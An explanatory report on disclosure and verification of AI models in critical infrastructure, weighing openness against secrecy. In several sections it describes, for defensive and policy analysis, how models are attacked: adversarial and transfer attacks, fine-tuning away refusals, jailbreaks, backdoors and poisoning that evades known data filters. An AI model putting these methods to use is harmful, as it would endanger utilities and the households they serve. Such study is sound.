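# Transparency and Verification of AI Systems in Security-Critical Infrastructure

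## AI in infrastructure, and what there is to disclose or verify

Critical infrastructure consists of the systems whose failure would endanger life or essential services, such as electricity, water and transport. Operators run these systems through operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that monitors and controls physical processes. Examples include water-main sensors, valve controllers and control-room screens. Operators have used statistical models in OT for many years. More recently they have added machine-learning models, which derive their behaviour from data instead of rules written by engineers, and large language models (LLMs), which take instructions in ordinary language and reply in text. An engineer can check a written rule by reading it, but a neural network's behaviour depends on its weights, the learned numbers inside it, and nobody can tell just by reading them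 how the network will respond to an unfamiliar input.

Owners, regulators and the public need facts about such a component before they can rely on it, and somebody has to disclose or prove those facts. Some of those facts are also useful to an attacker. Transparency here means disclosing facts about an AI system to a named party.

### Where the AI sits

Engineers describe the layout of an industrial network with the Purdue Model, a hierarchy that runs from the devices that touch the physical process up to the company's office computers. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) gives examples of AI at each level. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote this guidance for operators jointly with agencies from six other countries.

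| Level | What it contains | What AI does there |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, and actuators such as valves and motors | The devices supply data on which developers train predictive models |
| 1: local controllers | Programmable controllers that regulate one process automatically | Small pre-trained models detect anomalies, balance loads or maintain a known safe state |
| 2: local supervision | Supervisory control systems and operators' screens for one process | Predictive models look for early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
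| 3: site-wide supervision | Systems that oversee a whole site, and databases of past readings | Predictive models estimate when equipment will need maintenance; some systems recommend actions |
| 4 and 5: enterprise and business networks | Corporate IT | LLMs and AI agents (software that takes actions on its own) speed up business processes; other models analyse OT and IT data for threats |

The table includes both established and potential uses, so a use's inclusion doesn't mean that many plants have adopted it. Companies generally use predictive models at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5, where the language models sometimes work on data exported from the OT network.

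Forecasting and maintenance are typical uses of predictive models. T&D World's *How AI Is Reinventing the Grid, One Algorithm at a Time* describes how the British grid operator National Grid ESO worked with the non-profit Open Climate Fix to apply deep learning to solar and wind forecasting. Con Edison, which supplies New York City, told Utility Dive that it uses AI to identify potential equipment problems before customers notice them.

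Owners of power lines and generators in California must file a request before they take equipment out of service, and staff at the California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs most of the state's grid, check each one. *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, by Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan of CAISO, describes a pilot of Genie, a language model tool from the software company OATI. Genie is meant to flag anomalies in new requests, answer questions about which of them could limit a given transmission path the next day, and recommend next steps. A search function retrieves relevant procedures and past requests, and the language model uses them to write an answer with references. Operators make the final decision. According to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*, OATI divided the work among many small agents so that engineers could validate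 each task separately before combining them.

According to its vendor, the tool has since gone into production. Khuhro (2026), a senior vice president of OATI, writes in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* that the tool analyses more than 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes each night, and that staff take about 40 hours to review a day's requests. Reviewers read the tool's analysis before they start, so the two figures do not show how much time it saves. They also do not measure accuracy, and Khuhro gives no error rate. When someone at the industry panel that Khuhro reports on asked how to test for events that a model misses, the panel recommended comparison with classical methods and a second look by a human.

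The California tool is also hard to place in the Purdue scheme. It is a language model, but it handles information about which lines and generators will be out of service tomorrow, and one of its agents continuously monitors critical outages and alerts staff. A tool that only advises can still affect physical operation when someone acts on its advice.

Outsiders cannot easily establish how much AI of either kind is in use elsewhere. *Conn. AG, Advocate Want Utility Regulator To Probe AI Use* (Keller, 2026) reports that Connecticut's attorney general and a ratepayers' advocate asked state regulators in October 2026 to find out whether companies use AI to help manage electric, gas and water systems. The research organisation RAND wants regulators to require power companies to report any use of AI in the electric system. The companies themselves may not know much more. In *Utilities turn to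 AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026), one expert estimates that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it did and why.

### What there is to disclose, and to whom

The least a company can disclose is that it uses an AI component. It can also disclose six other things: the weights, the training data, the training pipeline, the defences, the test results, and explanations of individual outputs.

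*Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) gives working definitions of three of these for language models. Open weights let anyone run, inspect and change the model. Open data means that the developer publishes all or most of the data used in every stage of training, or at least a list of sources exact enough for others to largely reconstruct it. A list is weaker because linked material can change or disappear. An open pipeline includes documentation and the code for data preparation, training and evaluation; developers differ on whether it also includes logs, settings and intermediate versions of the model.

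As of October 2026, the most widely used language models are either fully closed or open only in their weights. In a smaller group, including OLMo from the American institute Ai2 and the Swiss model Apertus 1.5, the training data and training pipeline are open too. Zingg and colleagues list no notable model whose developer published the data or the pipeline but kept the weights closed, although that combination would let outsiders study how a model was made without giving them the model. Even a fully open model can have training data whose origins outsiders can't fully inspect, because developers often train partly on text generated by closed models.

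The checks users can run depend on how open a model is. Users of a closed model can query it, repeat published benchmarks, and compare its behaviour over time to detect whether the provider has swapped it for another. If the model is fully open, they can also confirm that their files match the published ones, read the code, search the data, probe the weights, and retrain parts of the model.

The same three objects exist for a small predictive model in a pumping station, but its training data may be the plant's own records. CISA and its partners warn that a model can retain measurements such as pressures and flow rates in statistical form, and that these can reveal how a site behaves. Publishing the model's weights may therefore also disclose information about the plant.

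A developer can reveal a system's defences while keeping the weights secret, or the reverse, so defences are a separate object of disclosure. The developer may describe a filter in full or state only that the model has had some training against attacks. Test results record what testers tried, on which version of the system, and where it failed. Explanations concern a single output, such as why the system flagged a particular electrical transformer today. CISA calls this "explainability" and uses "transparency" for openness about the system as a whole. This section uses "transparency" for both, since an explanation is also a disclosure to somebody. The agencies consider it an open question whether current explanation tools are good enough for OT. RAND is concerned about cases where no explanation is available, so that nobody can understand the cause of a harmful decision or correct it.

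The audiences for disclosure are the public, the operator, the auditor and the regulator. Anything disclosed to the public also reaches attackers. An operator mostly needs to know under what conditions the system fails and how to run the plant without it. An auditor may need deep access to weights and data, but that access can be confidential, and the auditor can publish a judgement without the underlying material. Regulators sometimes need less, because they can examine a utility's procedures without seeing the weights. Utility Dive reports that New York's utility regulator intends to evaluate utilities' AI procedures against accepted governance frameworks.

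Other companies on the same network may be another audience for disclosure, because one company's opaque use of AI could cause problems for its neighbours. RAND researchers ran thousands of simulations of a power grid, giving AI to a growing number of its operators. Past a certain point, the whole grid's performance began to decline because operators without AI struggled to make sense of the others' unexpected moves. The result comes from a working paper, and real grid operators have coordination rules that may reduce the effect.

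Whether a system is transparent therefore depends on who discloses what, and to whom. For example, a vendor could give the operator a list of failure conditions, show the weights to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement, file test results with the regulator, and tell the public only that the system exists.

### Adversarial examples and what the attacker knows

The attack that researchers have studied most closely is the adversarial example, an input that someone has altered slightly, on purpose, so that a model gives a wrong output. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, use the standard definition. Let *M* be the model, *x* an input and *y* its correct label. The attacker looks for a disturbance δ such that

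M(x + δ) ≠ y, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

The expression ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any single number in the input, and ε is the limit on that change. Without this limit the problem would be trivial, since the attacker could replace a picture of a dog with a picture of a cat. In experiments on two standard image collections, Fenaux and colleagues set ε to 8/255 for one and 4/255 for the other. If each colour value of a pixel is a whole number from 0 to 255, it can change by at most 8 in the first collection and 4 in the second. A targeted attack has the stricter aim of producing one particular wrong label. A model's adversarial accuracy is the share of inputs it still answers correctly under attack.

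The definition has to be adapted for infrastructure. Suppose a model uses twenty sensor readings to judge whether a pump is healthy. If each reading is on a scale from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.02, the attacker may shift every reading by up to two per cent of its range. In the image experiments, the bound keeps the change invisible to the human eye. At a pump, the limit depends on which changes the plant's plausibility checks accept and how many sensors the attacker can reach, so the values of ε from image research do not apply.

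An attacker's method depends on what they know about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the weights, so they can calculate how each number in the input affects the output and change every number in the most damaging direction. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and observe the outputs, so they work by trial and error. In a transfer attack, the attacker obtains or trains a surrogate model, typically one trained on the same data as the real one, and uses it to prepare the altered input. They then submit that input to the real system once, without needing its weights or any earlier queries.

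Fenaux and colleagues regard transfer attacks as the most realistic of the three, because companies usually guard their weights and can limit the number of queries. The first reason does not apply to open-weight models, which infrastructure operators have a reason to choose. Khuhro reports that suppliers offer to run an open-weight model on the operator's premises when a control room cannot accept outside connections. This keeps operational data on site, but an attacker can download the same base model. If the operator adapts the model to local data, the attacker no longer has an exact copy but probably still has a close surrogate.

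An attacker's knowledge of the defences is separate from their access to the model. An adaptive attack is designed around a particular defence and can use any of the three methods.

Some attackers tamper with a model before it is in use. Besides the adversary who only submits inputs, Zingg and colleagues distinguish three others. One is an outsider who places harmful examples where developers collect training data (data poisoning) or circulates a tampered copy of the model. The others are an insider at the developer and a developer who is itself malicious. Any of these three can plant a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Keeping the model secret does not protect against someone who built the flaw into it, so the defender has to find the flaw.

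### Safety and security, testing and proof

Engineers in this field distinguish safety from security. CISA and its partners use "safety" to mean physical safety, the absence of harm to people and property from the process under control. Security means the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and of the systems that hold it. A maintenance model that grows less accurate as the plant changes can endanger safety without any attack, while a thief who copies network diagrams breaches security without hurting anyone. Someone who feeds false readings to the pump monitor breaches security and endangers safety.

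Error rates are useful evidence about the risk of accidents. A model that errs on one reading in ten thousand may be acceptable if there is a backup. But an attacker will search for that one reading and supply it deliberately, so a low error rate in normal operation is very little evidence that the system is safe from attack.

Testing means running the system on selected inputs and checking the results. If each of the pump monitor's 20 sensor readings is a whole number that an attacker can shift by up to four steps either way, each sensor has nine possible values. That makes 9²⁰, or about 1.2 × 10¹⁹, combinations around a single normal state of the pump. A computer that tried a million a second would need about 385,000 years. Testers therefore try a sample of the combinations or attack the model with the best methods they have. A successful attack proves that the model has a weakness, but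 if the attack fails, a different one might still succeed.

Formal verification of the pump monitor would prove mathematically that no disturbance within ε changes its output for that state. Such proofs exist, but Fenaux and colleagues consider provable defences often impractical because they require so much computation. Defences such as training on attacked examples, rejecting suspicious inputs or cleaning them first need less computation but provide no guarantee. However much computing power is available, a proof covers only the stated property and set of inputs. It does not show how the monitor responds to larger disturbances or whether its original output was right. Testing and proof also require different disclosures, since a tester can work with queries alone, whereas whoever verifies a network's internal computation needs the weights.

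### Four views and the questions that divide them

Advocates of openness want developers to publish a system's weights, data and pipeline, because they expect many independent reviewers to find flaws that the developer missed. Advocates of restricted disclosure would share technical details only with those who need them, because they believe published details help attackers more than defenders. A third group favors graded access, in which auditors and regulators see far more than the public does. This group would use cryptography and trusted hardware to prove facts about a system while revealing little else. A fourth group assumes that important properties of the system will remain unverified, so it would limit what the system may do and surround it with simple monitors and fallback controls.

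Their disagreement turns largely on five questions of fact.

- How much do attackers gain from knowledge? If a surrogate serves them almost as well as the real weights, secrecy protects little.
- Does inspection find hidden flaws? Openness depends on this, and so does any audit under graded access.
- How much can anyone prove about models of the size now in use? The less it is, the stronger the case for limiting what they control.
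- Can defenders repair a flaw in time? Where a repair takes months, publishing the flaw may arm attackers for as long.
- Do operators receive what they need? Weights on a public website are of little use to a control room whose vendor has never explained when the alarm model fails.

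## The case for openness

Advocates of openness rely on an old rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even when an attacker knows how it works. Security researchers have extended the rule from ciphers to software. Whether it also applies to an AI model in a waterworks or a control room depends on how closely the model resembles a cipher.

### Kerckhoffs's principle and Shannon's maxim

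The rule goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist and cryptographer who taught in Paris. His *La cryptographie militaire* (January 1883) listed six requirements for a cipher that a whole army could use for years. Cryptographers now call one of them Kerckhoffs's principle: the system must not require secrecy, and it must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. By secrecy he meant hiding the tables, codebooks and machines. The key, a short piece of information that correspondents agree on, stays secret. Another requirement was that correspondents could remember the key without notes and change it whenever they liked.

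Kerckhoffs had practical reasons. The French army used codebooks, which are only safe while few people have them. He argued that if enough junior officers carried the book, the enemy might capture a copy in any engagement, even if every officer was loyal. In practice, therefore, only commanders-in-chief could use the system. He wanted a method that military schools could teach openly and that neighbouring countries were welcome to copy.

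He also complained that French experts were recommending ciphers that a moderately skilled codebreaker could solve in under an hour, and he attributed this partly to a lack of serious work on codebreaking. During the Russo-Turkish war, he wrote, a coded dispatch reached the war ministry on a Sunday, when the man in charge of ciphers was away. The minister asked his son, a staff officer, to try it without the key, and the son solved it within hours.

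The American mathematician Claude Shannon later turned the principle into a formal assumption. Shannon, in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), defined a cipher as a family of transformations, one for each key. If *M* is the message and the correspondents have chosen key *i*, the encrypted text is

E = TᵢM,

and the recipient recovers *M* by applying the inverse of Tᵢ. The enemy knows every transformation in the family and how likely each key is, and lacks only *i*. Cryptographers summarise this as Shannon's maxim, "the enemy knows the system". In a cipher that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another, the family has 26! members, or about 4 × 10²⁶. If it had only one, there would be no secrecy at all, since the codebreaker would know as much as the recipient.

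Shannon called his assumption that the enemy knows the system "pessimistic and hence safe". He thought it realistic in the long run because designers must expect the enemy to find out eventually. He also noted that any uncertainty about the system can count as part of the key, which gives a rough way to measure how much protection a secret provides. If a control room operator hides which of 16 popular open-weight models it uses, the secret is, in Shannon's terms, a key with 16 possible values, compared with about 3 × 10³⁸ for a modern 128-bit cipher key. An attacker can prepare for all 16 models.

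### Why security researchers distrust secrecy

In *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”*, Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) concede that keeping a design secret may make attacks harder if the company already uses the best available protections, because attackers first have to work out what they are attacking. They object to secrecy as the main protection, since a company that relies on it may feel safe while its system has many vulnerabilities. They add that decades of experience have shown that secrecy indirectly weakens designs.

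The full version of *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* explains that a flaw exists whether or not anyone has described it, so hiding the system doesn't stop a determined attacker from finding the flaw. When researchers publish a flaw, the designer comes under pressure to fix it and other designers learn to avoid it. Hall and colleagues regard openness as a way of reasoning about what to disclose and to whom, and don't conclude that companies should disclose every detail.

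Iran presumably tried hard to keep the workings of its nuclear facility at Natanz secret, but attackers still wrote Stuxnet, malicious software aimed at the plant's industrial control systems, and apparently used it successfully. In *Publish Your Threat Models!* (2025), Kohnfelder and Shostack, who have both written books on designing secure software, conclude from this case that dedicated attackers make their own roadmaps. But few attackers could mount such an operation, and this single case doesn't show how many weaker attackers secrecy deters.

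### Three parallels with AI

Hall and colleagues think AI developers can learn from three habits of the security community: stating exactly what a system does and does not guarantee, inviting outsiders to look for flaws, and building public trust in systems that people cannot avoid.

Security engineers state guarantees in a threat model, a document that records what could go wrong with a system and what its designers have done about it. A good one also lists the threats that the system does not withstand. Hall and colleagues find that AI researchers have put more work into defining what a system guarantees than into describing the limits of those guarantees. They want anyone who thinks of a new threat to be able to look up whether the design covers it. For a pump monitor with twenty sensors, the document might guarantee that the verdict stays the same if every reading shifts by up to two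 per cent of its range. It would also state that the guarantee does not hold if someone replaces a reading outright or has tampered with the training records. The operator would then know which sensors to guard, and nobody would have to publish the weights.

The argument for outside scrutiny is often called "many eyes", after a programmers' saying that with enough eyeballs all bugs are shallow. The US standards agency NIST applies the idea when it chooses new ciphers. It requires a full public description of every candidate, and anyone in the security community can try to break it. The full version of *The Pitfalls* gives another example, from the anonymisation of personal data. Companies and agencies once published "anonymised" census records and Netflix viewing histories, believing that nobody could identify the people in them. Some experts had doubts, but practice changed only after researchers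 re-identified people. That work also led to differential privacy, a mathematical framework for reasoning about such risks. The example supports publishing attacks, but it also shows the risk of publishing data, since nobody could take back the exposed records.

Hall and colleagues cite the security expert Bruce Schneier, who observed that open code is safer only when people study it and its developers fix bugs promptly. Kohnfelder and Shostack are more doubtful, and write of the "failure" of the argument that many eyes will find the bugs. An analyst who has only the code must first work out what its designers were trying to protect against, then check whether they succeeded, and only then look for bugs. Finding qualified people to do this is a serious problem for infrastructure. Thousands of people may examine a popular language model, but a monitor that a vendor trained for one pumping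 station could be public for years without a qualified person reading it, so the vendor would probably have to pay someone to review it.

The argument from public trust is strongest for essential services such as water, where a household can't easily choose another network. Most people will never read a cipher's specification, yet they benefit when specialists have checked the cipher that protects their bank card. Hall and colleagues argue that AI needs similar mechanisms where people cannot opt out, because users create little demand for openness and companies have little incentive to provide it. However, the mechanisms they list from other fields include certification, regulation and testing, and an inspector can certify a bridge without publishing its drawings. The parallel therefore supports independent checks more clearly than publication to everyone.

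### Publishing the threat model

Kohnfelder and Shostack want suppliers to publish their threat models. They count almost any document as a threat model if it describes the product, how it could fail or be attacked, the designers' countermeasures, and how well those worked. One precedent they cite is a generic model of threats to high-power charging stations for electric vehicles, from the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. It lists threats without countermeasures.

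Advocates of publishing threat models answer the objection that doing so would help attackers. They argue that a threat model describes how the designers secured a product, and that if publishing it would be dangerous, the danger probably comes from a real flaw. The supplier should then fix the flaw or redesign the product, because hiding the document would leave customers exposed to a weakness they don't know about.

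Openness still allows some secrets. The supplier can remove names, internal links and trade secrets from what it publishes, and can mention a protection without explaining it. Kohnfelder and Shostack compare this to banknotes. The public knows that printers include hidden details for detecting forgeries, but not what the details are. Other features, such as the special paper, also make the notes hard to copy, so revealing the hidden details would weaken the protection without destroying it. An AI supplier could likewise disclose that a second model cross-checks the first but keep the alarm thresholds private.

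Kohnfelder and Shostack have found a threat model too risky to publish only when they analysed a product that had already shipped and had to remain compatible with older versions. That exception matters a great deal in infrastructure, where plants run equipment for many years. They argue that customers then need the information even more, so that they can upgrade quickly. A utility that cannot upgrade soon gains less from publication and has reason to prefer that the supplier tell its customers privately. Kohnfelder and Shostack accept that confidential sharing is better than nothing, although it loses the benefit of wide review and makes it harder for buyers to compare products.

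Their evidence is experience and a list of precedents. They have not measured whether products with published threat models suffer fewer attacks, and they concede that publication can make an unprotected weakness easier to find and exploit. Their argument is convincing for new products, whose designers can still act on what they find, but weaker for a plant that must keep operating with a known flaw.

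### What plays the part of the key

A cipher's designers can publish everything except the key because the key is short, its owner can replace it easily, and someone who watches the cipher at work cannot deduce it. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) applies the last two conditions to neural networks by letting a defender keep a small secret, even from a white-box attacker, provided the secret is easy to replace and impossible to extract.

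The weights make a poor key, although they are the obvious candidate. They are also the mechanism, so they have to be present wherever the model runs, and a language model has billions of them. Replacing them means retraining the model and repeating the tests. A new cipher key makes the old one useless for reading future messages, but new weights may not offer the same protection. Transfer attacks depend on different models sharing weaknesses, so an input that fooled the old model may well fool its successor.

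Weights can also leak through ordinary use. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020) compares an attacker who submits inputs and studies the outputs to a codebreaker who can have any chosen text encrypted. Unlike ciphers, which cryptographers design to withstand this, models are designed mainly to be accurate. A supplier who keeps the weights on a locked server has therefore not necessarily kept them secret. However, the comparison does not imply that anyone can copy a large model this way, and the rounding in a network's arithmetic makes the attack considerably harder.

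Some researchers have tried to give networks a proper key. *Defending against adversarial attacks by randomized diversification* (2019) points out that most defences, such as training on attacked examples or filtering inputs, have no key and so give the defender no information advantage. They resemble Shannon's cipher with a single key. *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (2018) had already proposed adding a secret transformation to an image classifier. It assumed the attacker could know the architecture, have the training data and see every output. The defence worked against the best-known attacks of the time, but it was not tested against attackers with full white-box access.

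*Sitatapatra* (2019) describes a more modest aim. It builds a key into the network itself. Anyone who gets hold of a unit can still find inputs that fool it, but those inputs fail on units with a different key. According to the paper, individual keys are impractical for mass-market devices that cost a few dollars. A utility with a few hundred expensive controllers might be able to afford them, and one successful attack would then no longer work at every site.

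*Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Encrypted Patch Embeddings* (2023) reports that carefully designed adaptive attacks could bypass an earlier key-based defence, and cites a finding that cryptographic principles alone are not enough. Its own design uses several keys. These experiments used image classifiers, so it is uncertain how well the methods would work on sensor readings or text.

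An operator can also keep the secret outside the model. If each sensor signs its readings with an ordinary cryptographic key, an attacker who has the monitor's weights can calculate a harmful set of readings but cannot insert it into the network. This protection fails if the attacker takes over a sensor or holds a flame to a temperature probe. Someone also has to manage the keys. Kerckhoffs himself warned that an army should not count on being able to change keys at will during a long campaign. The same may be true of a utility with equipment at hundreds of remote sites.

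In the full version of their paper, Hall and colleagues identify two further differences between AI and conventional security. The first is that software engineers can usually separate a program's design from the private data that passes through it, but a model's training data helps determine what the model does. Outsiders may therefore need records that the owner cannot release in order to analyse the model properly. The second is that publishing the measures developers optimise can help people game them, and they know of no good equivalent in security research.

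Kerckhoffs's principle concerns what the enemy may know about a system, not how well its users understand it. *Large Language Models as a (Bad) Security Norm* (2025) confuses openness with understanding when it claims that language models violate the principle unless their users build them in-house and fully understand them. Publishing a model's weights doesn't make the model intelligible, and an operator can understand a system perfectly while still depending on its secrecy.

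### What researchers learn from open models

Defenders of openness reply that much of what is known about the weaknesses of models came from research on open-weight ones. This is likely, because outside researchers can use white-box methods only on models that developers have released or agreed to share. Research on closed models also faces legal obstacles. According to Hall and colleagues, the terms of service of many prominent AI tools forbid or discourage the work needed to find flaws, and some researchers have been told to redact their findings. Security researchers faced similar hostility in earlier decades, before many companies accepted coordinated disclosure, in which a researcher reports a flaw to the developer before making it public.

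The work on keys is a small example of this process. Researchers published their defences in detail, others worked out how to defeat them, and later designers took account of those attacks. If the first designers had kept their method secret, a utility might have bought and trusted a defence that could be defeated.

This is a strong argument for having some open models to study. It doesn't show that the model in a particular control room must be open, because researchers can learn how networks fail from other models of the same kind. However, many operators won't have a simple choice between a fully open model and a fully closed one. If a supplier has adapted an open-weight model for a plant, public research on the base model helps the plant's engineers find its weaknesses, but attackers can read the same research.

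## The case for restricting disclosure

Disclosure usually helps both attackers and defenders, so the case for restricting it depends on which side gains more. With open-source software, defenders often gain more, because reviewers can find flaws and developers can send every user a fix. Zingg and colleagues, at ETH Zurich, argue that defenders lose much of this advantage with language models, even when the weights, data and pipeline are all public. They reviewed research on language models, so their argument applies less directly to the small predictive models in pumping stations and substations.

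### How language models differ from open-source software

Anyone who doubts that a program came from its published code can often rebuild it and compare the two files bit by bit. Checking a language model this way would require retraining it, which few organisations can afford, and two runs of the same pipeline on the same data almost never produce the same weights. Even users who have the weights, the data and the pipeline must therefore trust the developer's word that the data and pipeline produced the weights. A dishonest developer could publish a clean dataset and release weights trained on a different one. Researchers are developing attested and verifiable training so that outsiders can check how a model was trained, but neither is practical yet for the largest models. A pump monitor with twenty inputs is easier to check because an auditor could retrain it cheaply and probably reproduce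 it if the vendor had recorded every setting.

Developers usually repair software by changing a few lines of code, and users receive the change through an app store or an automatic updater. Repairing a language model is much harder. Developers can train it a little further (fine-tuning) or try to make it forget a capability (unlearning), but these methods often fail to remove the flaw and sometimes only make it harder to find. According to Zingg and colleagues, only retraining from scratch removes a flaw with certainty, and that costs too much to repeat after every discovery. Even a model with clean training data can produce something harmful, because it composes new outputs. A utility that runs an open-weight model offline may also never hear of a repaired version, and if its engineers have adapted the model to their plant, the update may break their work.

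A software flaw mainly endangers whoever runs the software, which gives them a reason to install the repair. That incentive disappears with a jailbreak, an input that makes a model produce what its developers trained it to refuse. Someone who uses a jailbroken model to plan an attack on a waterworks will keep the flawed version, and other people's updates do not protect the waterworks. If attackers instead try to fool the model that monitors the waterworks' own pumps, the operator has a strong reason to repair it, but much of the harm would still fall on households that had no say in the choice of model.

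Programmers try to write code that other people can read, but nobody can read a model's weights in that way. The training data of the largest models is also too vast to search thoroughly enough, even with automated tools, so fewer outsiders can make use of what a developer publishes. This opacity can hinder attackers too, since someone who plants harmful examples in the data cannot easily predict what the model will learn from them. Zingg and colleagues also cite research that found no significant difference between open and closed software in the number or severity of vulnerabilities, which adds to the doubts about the "many eyes" argument for openness, even for ordinary software.

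### What each side gains from data, weights and pipeline

Publishing a model's training data lets attackers search it for gaps. Models refuse harmful requests less reliably in languages that are rare in their training data, and anyone with the data can identify those languages. A similar search might work on a plant's records. If a voltage-control model's training data includes only two ice storms, an attacker who reads the data knows to wait for another. Publication also lets users check whether the data included benchmark questions, and lets regulators check whether the developer removed hazardous material. It is much less useful for finding poisoned examples, because a few can be enough to compromise a model and attackers can disguise them.

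If a developer publishes only the web addresses of its training data, an attacker who gains control of one can change what the next developer downloads from it. Keeping training data secret protects it only partly, since researchers have extracted such data from closed models with ordinary queries. But publishing the data creates a legal risk for developers, because anyone can search it for copyrighted or personal material. It may also discourage contributions from organisations that want to keep their records private, as most utilities probably do.

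Zingg and colleagues consider open weights more useful to attackers than open data or an open pipeline. White-box attacks can outperform the best black-box ones, and anyone with the weights can cheaply fine-tune a model until it stops refusing harmful requests. Attacks developed on an open model sometimes work even on unrelated closed models, so one developer's release can make other developers' models less safe. Attackers can also circulate tampered copies, because many users will not check that their files match the published ones.

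Open weights make it only slightly easier to find out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Attacks that try to do this are generally weak against large general-purpose models but stronger against fine-tuned ones. A utility that fine-tunes a model on its own operating records should therefore be more careful with the resulting weights than with the public ones it started from.

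Defenders gain from open weights too. A utility that runs the model itself knows that the version it tested is the one in use, and it can scan the model for weaknesses and add its own safeguards. It also keeps access if the supplier withdraws or a government intervenes, as when the United States temporarily put export controls on two of Anthropic's models.

The comparison with open-source software holds up better for the pipeline, which is mostly code. Some models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share them, have come with malicious loading scripts, which reviewers can spot if the code is open. Reviewers can also check the order in which the code feeds data to the model, since an attacker can corrupt a model through the order alone. But a published pipeline may also describe the filters around a finished model, and there is some evidence that attackers succeed more often when they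 know these filters. An attacker who knows how a developer filters training data can create malicious training data that passes the filter. This is a serious loss because data filtering is one of the few safeguards that still work after the weights are public.

Zingg and colleagues conclude that, for current language models, openness about how to break a model favours the attacker, mainly because repairs are slow and cannot reach the copies that attackers keep. They add that finding a flaw depends largely on paying for computing power, and attackers may have more reason to pay. However, they do not measure how much openness adds to the risk. They concede that black-box attacks already succeed often, and where they do, secrecy about the weights prevents little.

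They recommend no single level of openness. Users who want to host and customise a model need the weights but may gain little from the data and pipeline. A closed model may better suit users with little technical expertise. If a government has to approve every model, the developer can publish everything or give an auditor confidential access. In either case, the auditor cannot confirm that the disclosed pipeline produced the weights, so official approval may inspire more trust than it deserves. A large utility with its own data scientists resembles the users who host their own models, while a small waterworks is more like the users with little expertise and would have little use for the weights.

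### How often attackers can try, learn and share

Peter Swire, an American law professor who had worked on computer security policy in the Clinton administration, developed a more general account of when secrecy works. In a post to the Full Disclosure mailing list, Swire (2004) asked how far Kerckhoffs's assumption can be generalised beyond ciphers. The draft paper *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001) introduced his main example, a pit covered with leaves. The pit may catch the first trespasser, but anyone who gets past it can walk round it next time and tell others where it is. Secrecy therefore works best when attackers have only one attempt, learn little from it and cannot pass on what they learn.

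Swire also imagines a program with twelve paths in. The designer has put traps on eleven of them, and each trap permanently freezes the copy being attacked. An attacker with one copy has an 11 in 12 chance of failing. An attacker with many copies can try the paths in turn and needs 6.5 attempts on average, or (n + 1)/2 for *n* paths. If the designer reshuffles the traps after every attempt, the attacker learns nothing from earlier failures and the average rises to 12.

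Using the same arrangement at many sites makes a larger difference. Suppose a thousand sites have identical traps. The first break-in takes 6.5 attempts on average and the other 999 take one each, for a total of about 1,006. If every site has its own arrangement, the total is 6,500.

In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, Swire (2004) sorts disclosures by how much they help attackers and how much they help defenders, and names the four combinations.

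| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain: the information is harmless and adds little | Open source: publish |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military: keep it secret | Information sharing: both effects are large, so the choice depends on which is larger |

Suppose a utility has trained a model on its own records to control the voltage at one substation. An attacker has few chances to experiment, because a failed attempt may trigger an alarm and bring engineers to the site. Nobody else runs the same model, so whatever the attacker learns is of little use elsewhere. Few outsiders would review the model if the utility published it. The substation therefore belongs under "military" in Swire's classification, and Swire suggests that secrecy may protect a power grid in this way. An attacker who must disable several control centres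 at once cannot rehearse the attack or learn beforehand how the centres depend on one another.

Publishing the weights would remove this protection. Dave Aitel (2004), a critic on the same mailing list, objected that an attacker needs only one copy of a program and can run it as many times as necessary. Swire replied that attackers often lack continuous access to software on somebody else's system. Both points apply to the substation. While the weights stay private, an attacker must experiment on a monitored live system. Once the attacker has the weights, they can experiment unseen on a private computer and only need to reach the substation for the final attempt. A lightly adapted public model would have little of this protection to begin with.

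A vendor that sells one model to a thousand utilities has much less to gain from secrecy. An attacker needs to buy, steal or extract only one copy and can then reuse a successful attack at every customer's site. The vendor also cannot easily keep a flaw secret while repairing it, because it has to tell a thousand customers about the repair and somebody may leak the details. Outside review, meanwhile, could help every customer at once. This moves the product towards "open source", or towards "information sharing" if customers cannot install a repair quickly. The vendor could keep the model on its own servers and limit the number of queries, but many control rooms cannot depend on an outside connection. It could also supply each customer with a slightly different version, as Swire suggests for ordinary software, though this would help only if the versions did not share weaknesses.

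Swire makes an exception for surveillance. Someone who falls into a pit discovers it, but a burglar can pass a hidden camera many times without learning that it exists. Even a utility that publishes much else therefore has good reason to keep the details of an anomaly detector private if the detector quietly alerts staff. This reason is weaker if the detector shuts down a pump whenever it detects an anomaly, because attackers can learn its limits from the response.

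Swire's model organizes the considerations well but gives no way to calculate the answer. *Swire on Disclosure* (2004), on the Shostack + Friends Blog, points out that the model rates factors as high or low, without numbers. Swire acknowledged in 2001 that nobody had properly studied how fast knowledge of an attack spreads. The security experts he interviewed thought it often spread surprisingly slowly, because many attackers followed a script and gave up when a step failed. Those interviews are too old to be much evidence about attackers today.

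### Released weights and hostile states

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a developer who publishes a model's weights cannot withdraw every copy, because people store the files or upload them elsewhere. Developers who build on a released model inherit its flaws, and nobody can make them install an update. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) gives the example of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI that is downloaded more than three million times a month from Hugging Face. If OpenAI finds a danger in one of its closed models, by contrast, it can patch the model or stop offering it.

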